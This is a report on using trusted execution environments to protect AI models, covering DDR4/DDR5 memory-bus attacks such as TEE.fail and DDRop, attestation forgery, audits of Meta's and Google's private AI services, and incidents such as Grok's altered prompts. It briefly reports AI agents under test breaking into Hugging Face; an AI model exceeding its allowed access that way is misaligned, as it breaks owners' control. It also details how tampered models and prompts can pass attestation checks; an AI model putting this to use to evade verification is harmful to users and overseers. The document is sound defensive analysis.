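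Johnson and colleagues state that each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, so a tree with *n* levels covers 8ⁿ lines of 64 bytes. Early SGX often protected just 128 MB, which is 2²¹ (8⁷) lines, so seven levels are enough. One terabyte is 2³⁴ lines and needs 12 levels, because 11 levels cover only 2³³ lines.

Each time the processor reads a line from memory, it may have to fetch and check counters at several of those levels, or at all 12 in the worst case. Caching the upper levels avoids many of these reads, but Johnson and colleagues cite numerous studies in which the tree slowed down programs that used a lot of SGX memory. The counters also take up eight bytes for every 64-byte line, which comes to 16 MB for 128 MB of data and 128 GB for a terabyte, not counting the upper levels.

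Intel removed the integrity tree when it adapted SGX for servers with several processors, so that only encryption added a small delay to each memory access. Johnson and colleagues, all at Intel, described the consequences in a paper the company first published in March 2021, four years before the cheap attacks appeared. The new version had no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks. It protected confidentiality only against someone who saw the ciphertext once, not against someone who watched it change.

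### Attacks on DDR4 servers

For a long time, tapping a server's memory bus looked too expensive for most attackers. Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone could follow an enclave's pattern of memory accesses, because the addresses on the bus are not encrypted. They estimated that such a set-up would cost around $170,000, which the researchers behind a later attack, TEE.fail, considered vastly overestimated.

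In 2024, an attack called BadRAM broke AMD's protections with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. It used *aliasing*, which makes two addresses refer to the same location in a memory module. The processor's ownership records may protect one address but not the other, so an attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected one. Intel and AMD responded with fixes that check for aliases when the server starts.

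Battering RAM, which many of the same researchers disclosed in September 2025, gets around that check. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts and redirects addresses only later (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack worked against both Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. KU Leuven, where several of the researchers work, says the device costs less than 50 euros. On SGX, the attack let the researchers read and write protected memory at will, so an attacker could alter a program after it had passed attestation.

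WireTap, which another team made public at the same time, records the ciphertext on the memory bus of a DDR4 server without altering it and builds a dictionary matching ciphertexts to values. The team used this dictionary to extract a key that signs SGX attestation reports. The equipment cost about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an assessment by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at under 45 minutes.

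### How TEE.fail extracted a signing key

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended this method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, in *TEE.fail*. They built their set-up for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment and tested it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5. The Ritual developer says the attack takes about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts it at three minutes.

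The attack also requires a compromised operating system kernel. Intel's protections need at least eight DDR5 modules, which together have 16 channels, but the device can monitor only one. The researchers modified the kernel so that the data they wanted passed through that channel, and forced the processor to fetch the data from memory instead of its cache.

They then watched the server sign an attestation report. The signature uses a secret number *k*, which the program chooses afresh each time. If *h* is the digest of the report, *r* and *s* are the two parts of the signature, *n* is a public constant and *d* is the signing key, then

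*s* = (*h* + *rd*) / *k* (mod *n*).

Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange this to find the key:

*d* = (*sk* − *h*) / *r* (mod *n*).

The program fills a small table with precomputed values, then works through *k* a few bits at a time and looks up the entry for each group. Suppose it takes two bits at a time, and the attacker has matched the ciphertexts 8B, 2E, C4 and 71 to the table entries for 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the bus then carries 2E followed by C4, the bits are 01 and 10, so *k* is 0110 in binary, or 6.

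For a small example, let *n* = 23, *h* = 4, *k* = 6, *r* = 7 and *s* = 15. Then *sk* − *h* is 86, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. Dividing by 7 here means finding a number that leaves the same remainder when multiplied by 7. Since 7 × 9 = 63 also leaves 17, the signing key is 9. Real keys are vastly larger, but Chuang and colleagues also needed only one signature.

The extracted key certifies other attestation keys, so the researchers could create their own and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. The key came from a machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status, so the usual advice to reject unpatched servers would not have helped.

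On AMD servers, the researchers extracted a signing key from standard encryption software running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's ciphertext hiding was on, but it only stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. If a developer used such a machine to sign system prompts, an attacker with the key could sign altered prompts.

### A GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues also used the stolen Intel key to make GPU work pass as protected when it was not. An attack of this kind can go as follows:

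1. The verifier asks for evidence from the CPU and the GPU and supplies a nonce.
2. The attacker forges a CPU report that contains the nonce and the measurement of the approved software.
3. The attacker sends the nonce to a genuine protected GPU in a different computer, which returns a valid report.
4. The verifier finds that both reports are valid and recent, and accepts the service.
5. The attacker runs the work on a machine without any protection.

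The GPU and its report are genuine, but the only evidence that the GPU is connected to the CPU comes from the measured software in the virtual machine. Once the attacker can forge that measurement, a verifier can no longer tell whether the GPU's report comes from the computer doing the work.

The researchers demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software inside TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. An operator who did the same could edit the system prompt or replace the model, and users' attestation checks would still pass.

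A single stolen key can also undermine trust in machines that nobody has tampered with. Verifiers often accept any genuine processor whose software is up to date, and Intel's certificate does not show who owns the processor or where it is. An attacker could therefore buy a server, extract its key at home and pose as a machine in a guarded data centre, and the user could not tell the difference.

Extracting a key from one server does more damage when many servers share the same secret. The team also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain service that stores one master key in the enclaves of all its validators. The researchers extracted a private key from one enclave and used it to obtain the master key. A developer who gives every server the same key to a model's weights takes a similar risk, because compromising one server is enough to expose the weights.

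### DDRop and the forged launch measurement

TEE.fail reads memory traffic but does not change it. Its equipment also requires a slower memory bus, which an operator might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations with an interposer that makes the memory module discard chosen writes and hides the resulting error from the processor. The interposer runs at full DDR5 speed, takes minutes to install and costs $159 in parts, excluding assembly and research. Once it is installed, the attacker does the rest in software.

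On Intel TDX, the researchers attacked the private page tables, which only the TDX module can edit. The module first fills each new page for these tables with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the page keeps ciphertext that the attacker prepared earlier, which decrypts into usable entries. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address in the server's memory. The researchers report that this step works every time.

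They used it in two ways. The first was to turn on debugging in somebody else's virtual machine. As in Fabricked, overwriting the encrypted setting without the key works about half the time. The attacker can then copy the machine's memory in readable form and restore the original setting, and the victim's attestation report looks the same as before. The attack works only in TDX's logical integrity mode.

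The other attack forges a launch measurement and works in both integrity modes. The attacker starts a virtual machine with any software. The machine's control record is encrypted under its own key, so the attacker can use the altered page tables to write exact values into the record, including the measurement of an approved machine. The TDX module then produces a valid report with the false measurement. In the dosing example, an administrator could start a version without the word "Never", copy in the approved measurement and receive the key to the weights.

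Cryptographic integrity does not prevent this because its tags detect changes made under the wrong key, and the attacker's changes use the right one.

De Meulemeester and colleagues call logical integrity the default, which contradicts Intel's white paper. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) also treats the stronger mode as optional.

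AMD SEV-SNP lacks freshness too, but SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect there as more limited.

| Attack | Made public | Memory | Equipment | Access needed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Under 45 minutes with the server | SGX attestation key extracted |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $50 | Time to install the interposer | Protected SGX memory read and changed; SEV-SNP also broken |
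| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | 3–15 minutes, plus control of the kernel | Intel attestation key extracted; signing key taken from an AMD guest |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | One short visit, plus control of the host's software | TDX memory copied and launch measurement forged |

These costs are trivial next to the value of a frontier model. The difficult part for an attacker is getting to the server.

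### Are physical attacks part of the bargain?

Intel and AMD both say that their products are not meant to stop these attacks. Intel decided not to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, and it kept to that position for DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Both companies took the same view of DDRop, according to SC Media.

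The vendors have a fair case, because they published these limits years earlier and a chip maker can reasonably leave physical security to the data centre's operator.

The researchers answer that customers buy the technology to protect themselves from whoever operates the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways an attacker could get the brief physical access DDRop needs, including a rogue technician, tampering during delivery and a legal order. Chuang and colleagues found applications that used TEEs specifically to avoid trusting the operator, although the hardware relies on that operator for physical security.

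A 2021 Intel paper shows how the misunderstanding could arise. Johnson and colleagues write that owners of cloud hardware would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us", but a table later in the paper lists the hardware protections that the server version gives up. A customer who heard that message and never read the table would expect too much. Vendors can honestly exclude physical attacks in a technical specification, but that exclusion is incompatible with any claim that the customer need not trust the cloud company.

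Some people who have worked on the technology agree. The Ritual developer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, as saying that using the technology to remove the host from the trust boundary is a bad idea. She values it for making it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data. The evidence better supports this more modest aim.

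### What could be done

Checking for aliases at start-up stops simple versions of the attack, but Shen and Qin confirm that Battering RAM evades it. The check does not help against DDRop, which creates no aliases. Repeating the check while the server runs would be more likely to catch Battering RAM, but it would still miss a device that only observes memory traffic.

For processors that support it, Intel recommends cryptographic integrity as a defence against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. It is worth turning on because it also blocks DDRop's attack on other customers' machines. A full fix would need encryption that changes with every write and a way to check freshness. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says it cannot change the encryption engine through microcode, so current servers will stay vulnerable as long as they are in use.

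New hardware could offer better protection. *Secure Scattered Memory* describes a research design that protects against replay and reduces performance by about 10% compared with the encryption mode servers use today. Many AI operators could accept that reduction, but a finished processor may perform differently from the research design.

#### Proving where a server is

Until such hardware exists, a verifier can check who controls the machine as well as what it runs. *TEE Anchor* describes a simple way to do this using each processor's unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate. The organisation that owns the server signs a certificate for that identifier, and the verifier checks that it matches the one the processor presents. An attacker with a key stolen from another processor fails the check because the manufacturer's certificate ties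 the key to the other processor. In tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel machines.

Several other schemes do a similar job. The comparison below draws mainly on *TEE Anchor*, which naturally favours its own design.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the server | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD processors only, and apparently not open to other organisations |
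| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The server's owner | Intel processors only |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation, for its own servers | A prototype, and users must trust the organisation's physical security |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud company, through a TPM | Takes 300–550 milliseconds and adds the TPM's own weaknesses |
| Proof of Cloud | A group of independent organisations | Needs physical witnesses and a majority vote for each addition |

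Not all cloud companies provide such proof. The Ritual developer found that an ordinary TDX machine at Google carried no signed statement that it was in a Google data centre, so somebody could run Google's published firmware on a server at home and get a report that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on a solution. Microsoft provided such a statement, but the underlying hardware report measured Microsoft's software instead of the customer's.

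Location checks also fail if a technician inside an approved data centre extracts a server's key, and better certificates cannot fix this. Reports forged with that key carry the approved identifier, so the check will accept them from anywhere until the owner withdraws the certificate. On Intel servers, a factory reset gives the machine a new identifier and makes old ownership certificates useless, but this helps only once someone suspects a theft.

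The schemes are therefore useful against outsiders who own a server. They offer little protection to a customer who distrusts the cloud company, because they prove that the company holds the machine. A developer who runs models on its own premises benefits more, since it can vouch for its own machines and release keys only to them.

#### Guards and second opinions

Protection then depends on the data centre's physical security. According to the Ritual developer, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric access control and six layers of physical security, so an attack like TEE.fail would involve several people and probably leave traces. A government that can compel the cloud company may also have less conspicuous options than an interposer. This argument is reasonable, but DDRop weakens it a little because the attacker needs only one short visit and can do the rest in software.

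Inspections would help against DDRop because its board has to stay in the server for as long as the attacker wants to drop writes. They would not help much against TEE.fail, because the attacker can remove the equipment once they have the key. A sealed enclosure like that of some HSMs would address both attacks, but ordinary servers do not have one.

Integrity can also be checked without trusting any single data centre. The Ritual developer points out that if several operators run the same workload, one honest operator is enough to reveal that another has changed the result. A model developer could send a sample of requests to servers in two companies' data centres and compare the answers. The comparison would have to allow for small numerical differences between machines, which can change a language model's wording even when the weights are identical. Running the model at both companies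 would make tampering easier to detect, but it would also put the weights in more places where someone could try to steal them.

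## Evidence from services in use: designs, audits and incidents

Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services for the general public on protected hardware. They built these services mainly to keep users' data private, even from their own staff. This requires protecting the serving software from modification, because an administrator who could alter it could make it copy users' data. But an altered model could give bad answers without exposing any messages, so the operators have less reason to let outsiders examine the weights and the system prompt.

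### What outsiders can check

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests that need a lot of computing power. Its design rules out any interface that would let the company's engineers bypass the privacy protections, even during an outage, and rules out loading extra software onto a running server.

Apple promised to record measurements of all Private Cloud Compute code in a public log and to publish every production software image, in a pledge quoted by the German technology site ComputerBase. In October 2024, Apple released a security guide, along with program files and source code for key components. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual research environment in which anyone with a suitable Mac can download each release, check that the log is consistent, and run or modify the software.

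The research environment uses an adapted kernel and start-up process and runs demonstration models. Researchers can use the environment to study the serving software closely, but not to inspect Apple's servers or the model that answers real users.

Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests replies. It runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and on H100 GPUs. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and a small start-up program, which checks the rest of the system disk. Software on that disk then verifies every container, model and system prompt it loads. It also adds to the attestation evidence a proof that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has logged each item's digest. WhatsApp does not connect if an expected proof is missing.

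Each logged item has an expiry date, which makes it harder for an administrator to reinstall an old version. The virtual machine's base image expires after a few weeks, but a model can stay valid for months. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn items every three hours.

Eligible researchers can obtain the programs, but Meta keeps the models and system prompts private and logs only their digests. If Meta ran the dosing assistant and somebody deleted the word "Never" through the normal release process, the log entry would look like any routine update.

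Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models in the cloud for features on users' devices. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) describes two kinds of protected machine. Servers that receive and direct requests run in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. The models run on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. Google says its hardened TPU platform gives protection comparable to a TEE and that nobody can log in to it.

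Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, explain how a phone decides to trust one of these servers:

1. The phone encrypts its request so that only the holder of a particular private key can read it. The matching public key comes with the phone's software.
2. Google's internal key store holds the private key and uses it only for a server that presents an authorisation token.
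3. Borg Prime, the system that manages Google's computing tasks, issues the token after checking the server's attestation report.

The phone therefore relies on some of Google's systems to check others. Google publishes digests of the service's programs, but when NCC Group audited the service in 2025, only Google and auditors it had given access could verify the running components. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

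Cloud companies also rent protected machines to customers, who run their own software on them. Microsoft, for example, offers the H100 machines that Chrapek and colleagues benchmarked. The customer decides what to load and which measurements to accept, but the provider often supplies the firmware and part of the attestation process.

These machines can protect users' data, a developer's weights or both. NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for running proprietary models on someone else's servers, explicitly designed to protect both. The protected virtual machine fetches and unpacks the encrypted software itself, so the host never handles a readable copy.

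Some customers can also have another company check the attestation report. NCC Group's *Public Report* on Google's Confidential Space, a cloud service for sensitive workloads, describes a version that works with Intel's separate verification service. NCC Group tested it in 2025 in a production environment, with some features Google had not yet released.

| Service | Main aim | What it measures | Who can check | Software images |
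|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Protect users' data | All code, according to Apple | Users' devices and outside researchers | Published, with some source code |
| Meta Private Processing | Protect users' data | Code, models and system prompts | WhatsApp, using Cloudflare's log | Programs for eligible researchers; models and prompts private |
| Google Private AI Compute | Protect users' data | Software from start-up code to applications | Google's internal systems and auditors it admits | Digests only, as of November 2025 |
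| Rented machines with confidential GPUs | Protect data, weights or both | Launch software, plus whatever that software checks | The customer, often with the provider's help | Depends on the customer and the provider |

### The audits of Meta's service

Meta hired NCC Group and Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before launch. heise online's *Writing Help* reports 49 findings, 21 from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review and affirmed the system's strong privacy, but warned of remaining weak points.

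*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports the Trail of Bits audit. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the audit in February 2025, with access to the source code and deployed machines. They considered attacks by Meta insiders, including people with physical access. They later spent five engineer-days checking Meta's fixes.

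| Result of the fix review | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| All findings | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Two of the most serious flaws let the host change what the virtual machine did without changing its launch measurement. In one, the virtual machine read a settings file after the hardware had taken the measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a Meta insider could have added a line to this file that made the system load a program of their choice, and the attestation report would still have been valid. Trail of Bits was worried that such a program would copy users' messages, but it could also have changed the model's answers. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of settings and limits the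 characters they can contain.

The other flaw involved the tables that describe a virtual machine's hardware. The BadAML attack also exploited these tables. A hostile hypervisor could use them to define a fake device with permission to read and write protected memory. Meta added a digest of the expected tables to the launch measurement.

The service also failed to verify the GPU's attestation report, so it could have sent the model and users' messages to a GPU without full protection. WhatsApp accepted the firmware version that a server's processor reported without checking it against AMD's certificate. An attacker running old, vulnerable firmware could therefore have reported it as fully patched. Meta fixed both problems.

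Meta only partly fixed two high-severity findings. The first was that attestation did not prove that a processor belonged to Meta, so Meta began to record its processors' identities and publish them in a log. Hess and colleagues say that this still does not fully establish where a processor came from or whether anyone has tampered with it. The second was that outsiders could not rebuild the software images from source code. Trail of Bits begins its 2026 article by saying that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. This slightly overstates the fixes, although the article later gives the correct totals.

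Two low-severity findings concern the private items, which include the models and system prompts. The check on these items could fail silently, and judging by Meta's fix, the service might previously have started anyway. The items' digests also did not record how their files were arranged. Meta left this unfixed, arguing that it could not allow unmeasured code to run. The low ratings make sense in an audit about privacy, but someone mainly worried about altered answers might rank both findings higher.

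One of the fixes was incomplete. The attestation report originally contained no fresh value from the client, so an attacker who had once stolen a server's report and TLS key could have reused them indefinitely. Meta added a nonce from the TLS handshake, which prevents this reuse, but Sardar's team later showed that such a nonce does not stop relay attacks. Trail of Bits recommends a value derived from the whole handshake, which is closer to what the formal analysis requires.

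### The audit of Google's service

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute between April and September 2025. Anderson and colleagues list 11 findings and rate three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium-risk flaws let an attacker exhaust a program's resources, and the third might let someone identify a user from the timing of requests. None of the 11 findings includes a demonstrated way to alter a model.

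The published summary marks every finding as "reported", and Google said it was working on them. There is no fix review like the one for Meta's service.

Google's audit excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform and the phone apps, and several of the worst flaws in Meta's service were in those parts. The totals are therefore not evidence that Google's service is safer than Meta's.

Some of NCC Group's observations matter more for integrity than its formal findings. One function, meant to confirm that a connection belongs to the server that supplied the attestation report, returns success even when it receives no successful attestation result. This case should not arise in normal use, but an error elsewhere in the software could make the flaw dangerous. Cocos AI's software contained a similar mistake.

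The auditors also found that Google's documented procedure for verifying that it has approved a program did not explain how to check the keys that sign these approvals. Anyone following it would also have accepted a program signed with an attacker's key. The auditors could not easily tell whether the log covered configuration packages that affect security, and recommended adding any that were missing. Otherwise, a system prompt kept in such a package could change without being logged.

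Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design gives users strong protection from malicious insiders but not from Google as a whole, because the company could make Borg Prime issue a token to an altered server. They consider this unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the data. Cryptographic methods that compute on encrypted data could in theory remove the need to trust the hardware's maker, but they are far too slow for a modern AI model.

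Users have to trust the chip's maker, but a transparency log that their phones checked would make them less dependent on Google's internal systems to approve the software. Google's plans for outside inspection move in that direction.

### What an audit paid for by the operator can show

A company that pays for an audit sets its scope and usually decides whether to publish the results. The auditors may also depend on the company for evidence. NCC Group, for example, lacked the permissions to test directly whether a crash would save users' data to a file, so Google crashed the programs itself and showed the consultants the result over a shared screen. The consultants also reviewed more than 370 connections to other Google services, but only briefly and with limited background information.

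Hess and colleagues did not attempt physical attacks on Meta's servers or examine AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware. They warn that their findings are not a complete list of the system's flaws.

Commissioned audits are still valuable. Both companies gave the consultants access to source code that independent researchers cannot normally see. The Trail of Bits audit was also a serious review, since it reported eight high-severity flaws to a paying client and led to repairs before launch. Although such an audit is strong evidence that the reported flaws existed, it is only weak evidence that no others remain.

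The audit also covers software that soon changes. Meta plans to release a new base image every week, so the version that Trail of Bits tested in February 2025 is long out of date. Continuing inspection by outsiders can help. Meta's page for security researchers, *WhatsApp Private Processing*, offers a way to check the measurements of running servers and rewards for reporting flaws. Researchers can confirm which software is running, but they cannot read the private prompts.

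### A design that also protects weights

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and the AI developer Anthropic, sets out principles for services that protect users' data, a model's weights or both. It describes two ways to include an *accelerator* (a GPU or other AI chip) in the protected area.

With *native support*, the accelerator has its own TEE. If the accelerator obtains the decryption key directly, the CPU does not need a TEE, because it only passes along encrypted data that it cannot read. Otherwise, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, as with an H100.

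*Bridging* is for accelerators without such features. The system gives the CPU's TEE exclusive access to the accelerator, for example by blocking all other software from the PCIe connection. It can instead treat a whole virtual machine and its accelerator as one protected unit, although that unit then includes an operating system and its flaws. In either case, the weights cross the connection unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that bridging is "not airtight". They are mainly concerned about leaks, but someone who could tamper with the connection might also alter the weights in transit.

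The program inside the TEE is a general-purpose loader that decrypts and runs whatever model it receives. This is convenient because one approved program can serve many models and contains no secrets. But the loader's measurement does not identify the model, so the loader must also check the weights and include their digest in its attestation report.

The service that holds the decryption key needs just as much care. The paper considers three places for it:

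- **The cloud company's key service.** This is the easiest to set up. However, someone who takes over the model owner's administrator account can change the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking any hardware.
- **The owner's own server.** This prevents an attacker in the cloud account from changing the policy, but the owner has to build a secure key service that checks attestation reports correctly.
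- **A TEE.** The key never leaves protected hardware, but many protected virtual machines have no permanent storage in which to keep it.

For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. It also warns that an attacker could bring back a retired loader with a known flaw, so the owner has to withdraw each old version's access to the key.

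Whoever builds the loader could hide code in it. The paper's preferred safeguard is a *reproducible build*, in which each party compiles the same source code and confirms that it gets an identical program. Meta's software images were still not reproducible after the audit.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic analyse only the period when the model is answering requests, not training. They warn that a badly protected backup of the weights could defeat the scheme. They also leave out the connections between accelerators, a substantial omission because the largest models need several accelerators.

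### What frontier developers say they run

The paper presents a reference design. Neither company says that Anthropic runs Claude this way, and Irregular describes the work as a step towards future deployment.

Google and Meta describe production systems, and Google says its service runs the latest Gemini models. This is good evidence that a frontier developer can run large models on protected machines for a consumer product. It is much weaker evidence that the developer has protected its weights, because Google's promises cover users' data and it does not claim that other copies of Gemini have the same protection. An attacker could try to alter a copy in storage or on the training system before it reached the protected service.

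None of these documents describes a frontier developer that has sealed its main models against its own administrators throughout development and use. Developers may have stronger protections that they keep secret, but outsiders cannot count these as evidence.

### The unauthorised changes to Grok

The clearest public example of an unauthorised change to a deployed model's configuration involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior xAI engineer said that an employee had made the change without approval, and the company removed it.

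On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt and got around its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock.

Blocking the change would have required a serving program that accepted only signed prompts and a rule that no employee could sign one alone. The hardware would then have stopped administrators from replacing that program with one that skipped the check. As in the dosing example, signing the weights would not have helped, and neither would a confidential virtual machine that loaded the prompt from an unmeasured file.

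Much of this protection comes from requiring a second person's approval, which xAI could also have enforced with ordinary software. The hardware adds protection if the person making the change has enough access to disable that software. Too little is public about the employees' access to tell whether xAI needed the hardware.

Attestation could also make xAI's published prompts more useful, because publishing a prompt does not prove that the service is using it. If the attestation report included a digest of the prompt in use, a user's software could compare it with the digest of the published prompt and detect a secret change immediately.

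In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed a faulty update to the software around the model. If xAI had approved the update, protected hardware would not have prevented the posts, because the server would have been running the software xAI intended.

### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported in 2024 that the group had read email from 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including senior US officials. The attack did not involve AI, but someone who stole a developer's model-signing key could similarly pass off an altered model as genuine.

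Microsoft could not establish how or when the thieves obtained the key. It first suggested that they had found it in a file created by a crash, but later said it had found no such file containing the key. If the key had existed only inside a correctly working HSM, a crash on the attached server could not have exposed it.

Two other mistakes made the theft much worse, and an HSM would not have corrected either. Microsoft had created the key in 2016, and its systems still accepted it in 2023. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, but a software error let it unlock the email of companies and governments. Operators of signed models can take equivalent precautions by replacing keys regularly and limiting which models each key can be used to approve.

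Microsoft said in September 2024 that it had moved the signing keys for its main login systems into HSMs and was replacing them automatically. In April 2025 it said that it had moved the signing service for consumer accounts into confidential virtual machines and was moving the one for organisations. The HSM keeps the key from leaving, and the confidential virtual machine protects the program that requests signatures. The decision shows that a large company with recent experience of key theft considered the hardware worth using, but not that the hardware has stopped an attack since then.

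### What silence proves

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model hub, but there is no known public report that they altered any model files. If they had, users could have detected the change in signed files by checking the signature against a key they already trusted.

Known cases of tampering with deployed models are rare. This may be because few people attempt it, or because operators fail to notice attacks or choose not to disclose them. Suppose ten attackers each alter a hosted model in a year. If operators notice 20% of the attacks and disclose half of those, each attack has a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that none of the ten becomes public is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a year without a public case would not be surprising.

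The two incidents above suggest that detection can depend on luck. Users noticed Grok's altered prompts because one named Musk and Trump and the other produced bizarre answers. A prompt that slightly favoured one company's products could have gone unnoticed for much longer. In the Microsoft case, the US State Department spotted the intrusion in its own records and told Microsoft, which had not detected the forged tokens.

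The lack of known attacks on protected AI services is even harder to interpret. The services are only a few years old, and some laboratory attacks on their hardware leave no sign the victim could detect. Companies also rarely announce attacks that fail, so the public record would look much the same whether the hardware had stopped many attackers or none had tried.

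## What security planners recommend against the strongest attackers

The American research organisation RAND set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic professionals, SL3 cybercrime gangs and insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by leading state agencies. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), SL5 means a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions.

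That claim is very hard to test. Gekker and colleagues point out that no commercial red team (attackers hired to test a client's defences) can fully imitate a well-resourced state. Plans for SL5 therefore rest on expert judgement and engineering design.

RAND focused on model weights because a thief who has them can misuse the model almost without restraint. Later plans also focus on theft, so their value against modification must be assessed separately. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav helped write both RAND's 2024 report and the agenda by Gekker and colleagues, and three of the agenda's authors are named in the acknowledgements of a proposed SL5 standard. Because of this overlap, agreement between the documents is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

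### How experts ranked the hardware

The agenda, *AI Security Priorities*, draws on more than 20 experts. Five of the 30 people invited gave open-ended interviews, which helped produce a list of possible projects. Fourteen people then scored the projects for importance at a workshop, and seven others scored the effort each would take.

Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance out of 68 projects. A tamper-proof module for model weights ranked ninth, then eighth after the team merged two similar entries above it.

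The scoring lets one expert's rating change a project's rank considerably. Experts rated each project from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted for 100 points, a 4 for 10 and a 3 for 1. Confidential computing averaged 42.73 points, which is the result if four of eleven raters gave it a 5 and the other seven gave it a 4. One more 5 would have moved it to first place, and one fewer to tenth. Its exact rank therefore means little, although the experts agreed unusually closely that the technology matters.

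Both hardware projects did badly on cost-effectiveness, which the team calculated as

importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Confidential computing scored 0.02, the lowest of the 20 areas in the published table, and the weight module scored 0.03. The top-ranked area, a public library of security guidance, scored 2.29. Neither hardware project reached the top ten, and the paper doesn't give their exact ranks.

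The formula divides a project's value equally among everyone already working on it, so it gives a lower score to work in a field where chip makers and cloud companies are already active. If two projects had the same importance and effort, one with no existing efforts would score a hundred times higher than one with 99. A low score is a reason to doubt the value of one more research project, but it is little help in deciding whether an operator should turn on protection that its servers already have.

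Irregular, the security company that employs the lead author, helped design the interviews and the workshop. Two of the authors co-founded Irregular and own shares in it. The declared interests mostly concern red-teaming, auditing and standards, so they are less relevant to the hardware rankings. RAND's peer reviewers saw the declarations before starting their reviews. The disclosure statement does not list a funder, and the workshop participants were unpaid.

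For confidential computing, Gekker and colleagues recommend common formats for attestation reports, shared tools for managing keys, and protection for training as well as for deployed models. They call the gap between demonstrations and production systems substantial.

### A sealed module for the weights

A *secure weight module* would store a model's weights and do all the computation on them inside one tamper-resistant device. The server outside would send in a user's text and receive the model's answer, but the hardware would offer no command for reading the weights. An HSM protects a signing key in the same way, but it does only simple calculations, whereas this module would need the computing power of a full GPU.

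A TEE runs general-purpose software, and Gekker and colleagues say that even the best TEE deployments depend on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. A hostile hypervisor on the attached server could cut off the service but should not be able to reach the weights. The simpler design might also allow engineers to prove some of its security properties mathematically, which is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

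The proposed chip has two separate memories. One holds the weights, and the hardware can write to it only once. The other holds the user's input, intermediate results and the answer. Fixed pathways connect the two so that weights cannot leak into the second memory. An independent monitor raises an alarm if the chip performs an operation that is not on a short approved list.

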